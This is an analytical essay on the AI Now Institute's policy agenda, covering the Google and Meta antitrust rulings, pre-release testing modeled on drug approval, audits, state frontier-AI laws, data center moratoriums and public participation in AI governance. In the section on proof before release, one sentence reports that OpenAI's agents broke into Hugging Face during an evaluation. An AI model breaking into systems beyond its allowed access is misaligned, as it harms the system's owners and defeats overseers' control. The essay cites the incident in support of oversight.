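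It also lists milder rules. Cloud providers could not favor their own products, use what they learn from hosting customers to compete with them, or punish customers who build a rival product. Companies that make large models would have to let them run on any cloud. These rules would have barred Microsoft's threat over Bing data and the arrangement that kept OpenAI's models on Azure, without stopping anyone from investing. Their weakness is that a regulator has to detect favoritism inside a company's servers and contracts, which is harder than checking whether Google still owns a cloud business.

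### How the Google and Meta cases ended

By September 2026 the US government had tried three times to get courts to break up technology companies and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to break up the company and restrict its investments in AI companies, though it later scaled back the investment restrictions. On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused the breakup but limited Google's distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The American Economic Liberties Project's *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta's Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025) criticized the ruling for letting Google keep Chrome and Android and continue paying to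 be the default search engine on other companies' devices.

Generative AI was an important reason for Mehta's restraint. He saw it as a new threat to Google's search business, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). He also observed that AI companies had had some success getting their products onto devices. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* gives Perplexity's partnership with Motorola as an example. Brennan, AI Now's associate director, said the next day that the court had presented generative AI as "a magic solution for search competition". She argued that Google would use its search monopoly to win in AI, because it has trillions of search queries to train on, dozens of products for reaching consumers, and billions of dollars to invest.

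Brennan is right that a company can't be much of a threat to itself, and Google owns both the search engine and one of the leading AI models. Mehta's order partly addresses this, since it also bars exclusive distribution deals for Gemini, Google's AI app. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up with Google in the year since, which gives his caution some support. Moss (2025), in *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, thought Mehta had properly restrained the Justice Department, which wanted to restructure the market and partly regulate it. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) offers AI Now a more useful reading, concluding that antitrust cannot be the only tool when technology changes this fast.

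Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the court to throw out the verdict. The states want a ban on payments for default placement, arguing that without one Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

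In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online advertising. She has since ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but declined to make it sell its ad exchange, AdX. Google is appealing, and the Justice Department has not ruled out its own appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

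The government did worse against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly, because it now competed with apps such as TikTok. The commission has appealed. Meta answers, in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), that posts from friends make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram. The commission had allowed both purchases about a decade earlier, and the market had changed by the time of the trial. This is a good argument for AI Now's proposal to examine mergers more strictly at the start, because it suggests that undoing them later is difficult.

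### Proof before release

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay as much as $17.1 billion to settle claims that it knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Kak told Democracy Now! that the public could not rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm had happened. AI Now wants to put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show that a product is safe and does what they claim before anyone uses it. At present a patient or job applicant who suspects that an AI system is faulty has to prove it, usually without seeing how the system works, because the companies control that information.

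The AI Now Institute takes drug approval as a model for regulating AI. A manufacturer cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration accepts that trials show it is safe and effective, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to run good trials. AI Now cites *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by Anna Lenhart and Myers West, for the view that regulators learn most from testing before release when it focuses on a particular use. A chatbot that drafts letters well may still be bad at judging how many nurses a ward needs. A hospital that buys the system may not know how the developer trained the underlying model, so developers would also have to hand over that information. AI Now would also keep large AI models out of power grids, nuclear plants and military systems until they pass the safety tests engineers already use there.

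AI Now argues that no test is enough to justify some uses of AI. For these it favors bright-line rules, which ban a use outright instead of weighing costs and benefits in each case. Its examples include AI that scores people on their social behavior, denies health insurance claims, replaces public school teachers or purportedly detects emotions, and the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages. Such rules are easy to enforce because a regulator only has to show that the company did what the rule forbids. But they can be too broad. A ban on AI that denies health insurance claims would also outlaw a system that accurately rejects fraudulent ones.

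A drug has a stated purpose, while a general-purpose model can be used to write a poem or attack a computer network. Testing each application would miss dangers that come from the model itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release might have come too late. AI Now proposes regulating every stage, starting with data collection, but its proposals are far more detailed for applications than for dangerous experiments inside a laboratory.

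Approval could also favor large companies, which can afford long trials and specialist lawyers. Kak's reply to the same complaint about privacy law was that small firms can have lighter duties. That works less well here, because a faulty hospital system does just as much harm if a small company made it. The government could pay for some of the tests, but AI Now's 2025 agenda has no specific answer to this problem. But the industry's behavior suggests it expects to lose from stricter rules. It has fought even basic disclosure, and businesses objected that a 2024 Colorado law requiring disclosure placed an "undue burden" on them.

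### The dispute over audits

An algorithmic audit is a check of an AI system for error, bias or other harm, often by an outside party. The AI Now Institute said in 2023 that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI, because they leave the work of finding harm to people outside the company and nobody has agreed on what an auditor should measure. AI Now also thinks companies use audits to avoid stronger laws. With Microsoft's support, Washington State passed a facial recognition law that called for audits, although many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

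Yet audits have found problems in systems that nobody would have thought to ban. In a 2019 study that AI Now cites, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill people were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Hospitals have good reasons to look for the patients who need the most care, so auditing the algorithm made more sense than banning it.

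AI Now's position is less hostile than its slogans suggest. Kak told the Senate Commerce Committee that a privacy law should require audits or similar assessments. She wanted independent, well-funded outsiders to carry them out before release and again during use. She also wanted companies to abandon systems whose design made harm inevitable. The main disagreement is over what should happen after an auditor finds a problem.

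States have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, mostly through disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires reports within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will be the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

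None of these states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so their laws fall well short of drug approval. Illinois comes closest by AI Now's standards, because the company is no longer the only judge of whether it kept its promises. But an annual audit can easily miss a model that a company trains and releases between audits. New York's revenue threshold shows that a state can regulate the largest developers without burdening every startup.

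### Whether more competition means a faster race

If antitrust law succeeds, more companies may compete to build powerful AI, and each will worry that a rival will release its product first. Several companies could end up ignoring the public, instead of the previous two or three.

Kak's own testimony gives this objection some support. She blamed a sharp rise in privacy failures on companies "rushing to release new products and features to market before competitors," but later said it was no surprise that companies free from regulation and competitive pressure were "acting out." Both claims can be true of different markets, since Google may face little competitive pressure in search and a great deal in chatbots. If so, more competition in chatbots would probably make the rush worse.

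AI Now's 2025 agenda does not address the objection directly, but its proposals contain a partial answer. Airlines compete hard while meeting the same safety rules, and AI companies could do the same if bright-line rules and testing applied to all of them. Structural separation might also slow the race by reducing the money available for it. The order of the laws matters a great deal, because if a government broke up the companies years before it wrote the safety rules, they would race in the meantime without those rules to protect the public.

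### The antitrust waiver

Antitrust law may also stop companies from slowing AI development together. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, even for a good reason. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their claim, because executives can share an opinion without having made an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

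Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

AI Now does not appear to have taken a public position on the antitrust waiver. Its general argument counts against a broad one, which would let a few companies decide among themselves how fast AI develops. A law requiring all of them to slow down would need no waiver, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. But Congress may take years to pass such a law. Someone who expects a catastrophe sooner than that could reasonably accept a waiver limited to safety, especially if regulators attended the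 talks and published whatever the companies agreed.

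## How the public is supposed to take part

Congress would have to pass most of these laws and federal agencies would have to enforce them. By 2025 AI Now no longer expected that to happen without much more outside pressure. Regulators in several countries had studied the cloud market and questioned Big Tech's deals with AI startups, but AI Now complained that little enforcement or legislation had followed. It knew of only two US agencies with the staff to investigate AI systems, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both had lost much of that staff.

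In an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Kak said that her organization had concentrated on government policy, but that policy would fail unless people built power from below. They had to care about AI as something that affected their material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there." One practical reason to build power this way is that a new president can replace a sympathetic regulator, as Donald Trump did with Lina Khan, but can't easily undo a union contract or a county's zoning decision. AI Now still advises lawmakers. Myers West, for example, gave Senate testimony in 2026.

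### The road map

"Roadmap for Action," the closing chapter of AI Now's 2025 report, urges campaigners to start with issues where people are already losing money or services. Its examples are data centers, software that uses surveillance data to set prices and wages, and the cuts that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) made to federal agencies. It calls on workers to bargain over how their employers use AI, and on lawmakers to adopt a "zero-trust" agenda of bright-line rules, independent testing and antitrust measures. It also urges advocates who work separately on privacy, labor and competition to combine their campaigns, since a limit on collecting workers' data, for example, also denies employers the material to automate those workers' jobs. The final step it proposes is public funding for innovation that doesn't have AI at its center.

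Most of the road map tells people how to press companies and officials. One proposal goes further and would give councils of people affected by an AI system a formal say in whether anyone uses it at all. AI Now doesn't explain who would choose the members or what would happen when they disagreed.

### Nurses and other workers

Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow, wrote the road map's chapter on labor. Her main example of successful bargaining is National Nurses United. The union surveyed its members in 2024 and reported that AI undermined their clinical judgment and threatened patient safety. It then published a bill of rights for nurses and patients and raised the issue in contract negotiations.

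According to the union, nurses in Los Angeles won a promise from University of Southern California hospitals not to replace them with AI and to give their judgment a central role in decisions about care. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, nurses stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. Kaiser also had to set up a committee to oversee the system.

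If the union is right about the Kaiser software, the nurses caught an error that could have hurt patients. The survey is weaker evidence, because the union's members have an interest in keeping their jobs. Patients share the nurses' interest in safe staffing, but they took no part in the bargaining. The two groups' interests could differ if a system became good at the nurses' work.

State employees in Pennsylvania have something closer to the councils AI Now wants. Their union, SEIU Local 668, negotiated a worker board with Governor Josh Shapiro to oversee generative AI tools, along with human involvement at every step and monitoring for discrimination. But agreements like this require a union, and they govern how one employer uses AI, not what OpenAI or Google builds. Dehlendorf wants AI engineers to organize too, which could influence development directly, but she concedes that union membership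 in the technology industry is negligible.

### The fight over state laws

Most workers have no union but can still turn to their state legislature, though Congress has repeatedly considered taking away states' power to regulate AI. Kak testified in May 2025 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to the AI Now Institute. The Senate rejected it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill.

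Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then drafted a milder proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a June 2026 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), AI Now and more than a hundred other groups urged Congress to reject the draft. They approved of some parts, including federal rules on audits that state attorneys general could enforce, but said Congress could pass those parts without overriding state laws.

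Supporters of the draft said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how they develop it. The signatories replied that this distinction fails in practice. If a state bans chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon, a developer has to train its model to refuse, and can then argue that the law regulates development. The developer might lose in court, but a state attorney general with a small budget could decide that years of litigation weren't worth it. The letter cites a California bill on chatbots and children, which critics said would force companies to change how they trained their models.

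This argument also gives Congress a reason to act. If a rule about a model's behavior requires different training, and a company sells the same model everywhere, California's legislature is in effect making rules for people in Ohio who can't vote for it. The signatories propose a federal minimum that states can exceed, but that would still let the strictest large state shape the product for everyone. For now, someone who wants any public control over AI has good reason to keep the state laws, because Congress has not offered stronger ones.

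### Who can refuse a data center

Local officials can refuse to let a company build on a particular piece of land, even though they can't change how a model is trained. AI Now wants governments to stop new large data centers until they have protections in place. A county can require a public hearing and a study of noise and water use before it approves a site. A state can repeal tax breaks and make operators publish their energy and water use every quarter. Utility regulators can put data centers in a separate rate class and require long contracts to protect households from higher bills.

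Some communities had used these powers before the road map appeared. A county board in Virginia rejected a gas plant and data center campus over pollution, and the developer began to consider housing instead. By August 2026, hundreds of American communities had passed or were considering data center moratoriums, according to the AI Now Institute's *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!* (2026), an announcement for an online workshop on turning a pause into lasting rules.

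New York shows how quickly this pressure can work. In late May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul was still calling data centers "a local decision for municipalities" (French, *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). A week later, the legislature passed a one-year pause on new permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. Advocates had wanted three years (King, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). In July, four months before elections, Hochul ordered a narrower pause, which covers projects above 50 megawatts and lasts until the state finishes an environmental review. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) described it as the first statewide pause imposed by any governor.

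Other governors have resisted. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April, as Casper noted in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026), although legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen more states.

Hochul's earlier position raises a problem for AI Now, which defends local communities when Congress tries to overrule them. A statewide moratorium also overrules communities, including any town that would welcome a data center for the tax revenue. AI Now could answer that the town's neighbors share the power grid and would pay part of the cost. That is a good argument for state control, but by the same reasoning, Congress should have control where a grid crosses state lines.

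A pause in one state may also change only where a company builds, since a developer that can't get a permit in New York can apply in Texas and train the same model there. If enough states refused permits, companies would have less compute overall, and AI Now would count the slower growth as a change of direction. But companies would still decide how to use the compute they had, and they would probably keep the most profitable uses even if others were more useful. New York City's rules for schools do more to determine what AI is used for. They ban chatbots for a year for students through eighth grade and limit high schools to a few supervised programs.

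In its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), published ten days after the November 2026 elections, the AI Now Institute says voters gave it a mandate by rejecting the AI buildout and electing representatives who champion moratoria. It calls BAAJA a "backdoor bailout" and says the bill would speed up data center construction in return for "token ratepayer protections" and override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over Big Tech. The election victories show that a candidate can support a moratorium and win, but they are weaker evidence of what voters think about AI than a referendum on a particular data center would be, because people choose a representative for many reasons.

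### The People's AI Assembly

On October 19, two weeks before the elections, AI Now and More Perfect Union, a pro-labor media organization, held a People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall in New York City. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*, reports that the line to get in went around the block. Attendees included parents, some employees of AI companies, and students with signs against data centers. The event opened with a video of technology executives, whom the crowd booed.

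Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would urge Hochul to sign the legislature's broader moratorium, which would be harder for a later governor to cancel than her order. He also complained that talk of a race with China pushes humane concerns aside, and said students should learn how AI works so they don't treat it as "almost divine." Khan, whom Mamdani has chosen to lead the city's economic development board, rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, saying they didn't need one to make sure their products weren't hacking other governments. The writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein also spoke.

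The Assembly's clearest result was Mamdani's public commitment on the bill. The next day, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) reported a new city rule that would make businesses quickly connect customers to a person when a chatbot can't help them. City officials must have been working on the rule before the event, so the Assembly can't take credit for it. But it is the kind of modest, enforceable demand that AI Now's strategy needs, because anyone who has struggled with a customer service chatbot can see the point.

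### The companies' answer

The heads of AI companies mostly accept that there should be rules, but they expect to help write them and to keep deciding what to build. In a June 2025 New York Times op-ed, Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, as Kak had. He asked Congress instead for a national transparency standard that would require leading developers to publish how they test their models and guard against serious dangers. The case for this approach is that developers know the most about their models and the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate.

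AI Now thinks disclosure is "necessary, but never enough," and the companies' record supports this. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. A year later, they could describe the tests they had run but could not show that the tests had reduced any risk. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model wasn't among the most advanced. Amodei's standard would be legally binding, which fixes part of this problem, but a company could still release a dangerous model after publishing a candid account of it.

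In November 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published an essay that TechCrunch treated as an early attempt to shape the 2028 election. Kate Brennan of AI Now dismissed the essay as a private company's advocacy for policies that benefit it, and called it "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst," according to the AI Now Institute. That objection alone doesn't settle much, since AI Now had agreed with Anthropic's Amodei about the ten-year ban.

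At a council hearing in October, Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google which guardrail they would fight hardest, implying that lawmakers should pursue that one, according to his office's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026). The answer could show which rules the companies expect to hurt their business most, though they might also resist a rule because it is badly written.

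### Who speaks for the public

AI Now is also unelected, and the people at Webster Hall came because they already cared about the subject. Some researchers instead use "assembly" to mean a group selected at random to resemble the whole population. The members hear evidence and argue until they reach conclusions, a method that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* traces to scholars such as Hélène Landemore. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the first national assembly on AI governance in the United States, which Zhang's research team organized.

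A randomly selected group is more representative than a rally, but it usually cannot make anyone follow its advice. AI companies have also run public consultations. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. However, the company running a consultation can choose the question and ignore the answer. Unions can strike and voters can remove a governor, so AI Now's preference for organized groups makes sense, though it favors people who have the time and money to organize.

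The usual democratic argument is that advocates can be unelected as long as elected officials make the decision. This argument works in New York, where the legislature voted for the moratorium. It works less well for AI Now in Washington, because Trump was also elected and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

AI Now distinguishes public control of AI from government control. It wants advocates to define the public interest separately from the state's interest, because the two may conflict, especially for people vulnerable to state violence. Its main warning is DOGE, since a government can use AI to cut services that people depend on. Yet AI Now's agenda gives the government a lot to do, including breaking up cloud companies and deciding which products may be sold. Bright-line rules reduce the risk of government misuse, because they can bind public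 agencies too and leave officials less discretion. But AI Now offers no test for deciding who is right when it and an elected government disagree about what the public wants.

In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. More than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Opposition to AI and data centers has since grown, according to several surveys Yildirim cites. These results support AI Now's complaint about the companies but also suggest that many people would not trust the federal government to take over from them.

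### What the critics want built

The AI Now Institute's hopes for publicly funded AI depend on avoiding what happened to the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to give researchers computing power and data. A national commission proposed it in 2021, partly because the consolidation of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. When a pilot began in 2024, much of the computing came from the companies whose dominance had helped prompt the proposal. Nvidia offered $24 million worth, some of it on machines in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers, and OpenAI pledged $1 million in credits for using its models. AI Now acknowledges that the pilot helped more than three hundred researchers but thinks it left the industry's power intact.

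California has considered a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and New York's Empire AI combines over $400 million in public and private money for seven research institutions. AI Now wants such projects to avoid depending on private industry, stay out of military work, advance climate goals and support unionized workers. It also wants public agencies to hire experts who can judge whether AI is the right tool, and it suggests funding other technology, such as secure communications.

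AI Now criticizes other proposals for public AI as too vague, but its own is not much more specific. The institute sets clear conditions for what the public should refuse to fund, but says far less about what anyone should build, how much it would cost or who would run it. For example, it doesn't offer hospitals an alternative to Microsoft's or OpenAI's products.

AI Now has also settled the largest question in advance by saying that large-scale AI must be rejected. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes two other plans for AI because neither asks what ordinary people want from it, and the same objection applies to AI Now. If the public had a real choice, it might ask for a large, publicly owned model with cheap access and strict limits on surveillance. AI Now would then have to choose between its opposition to scale and its view that the public should decide.
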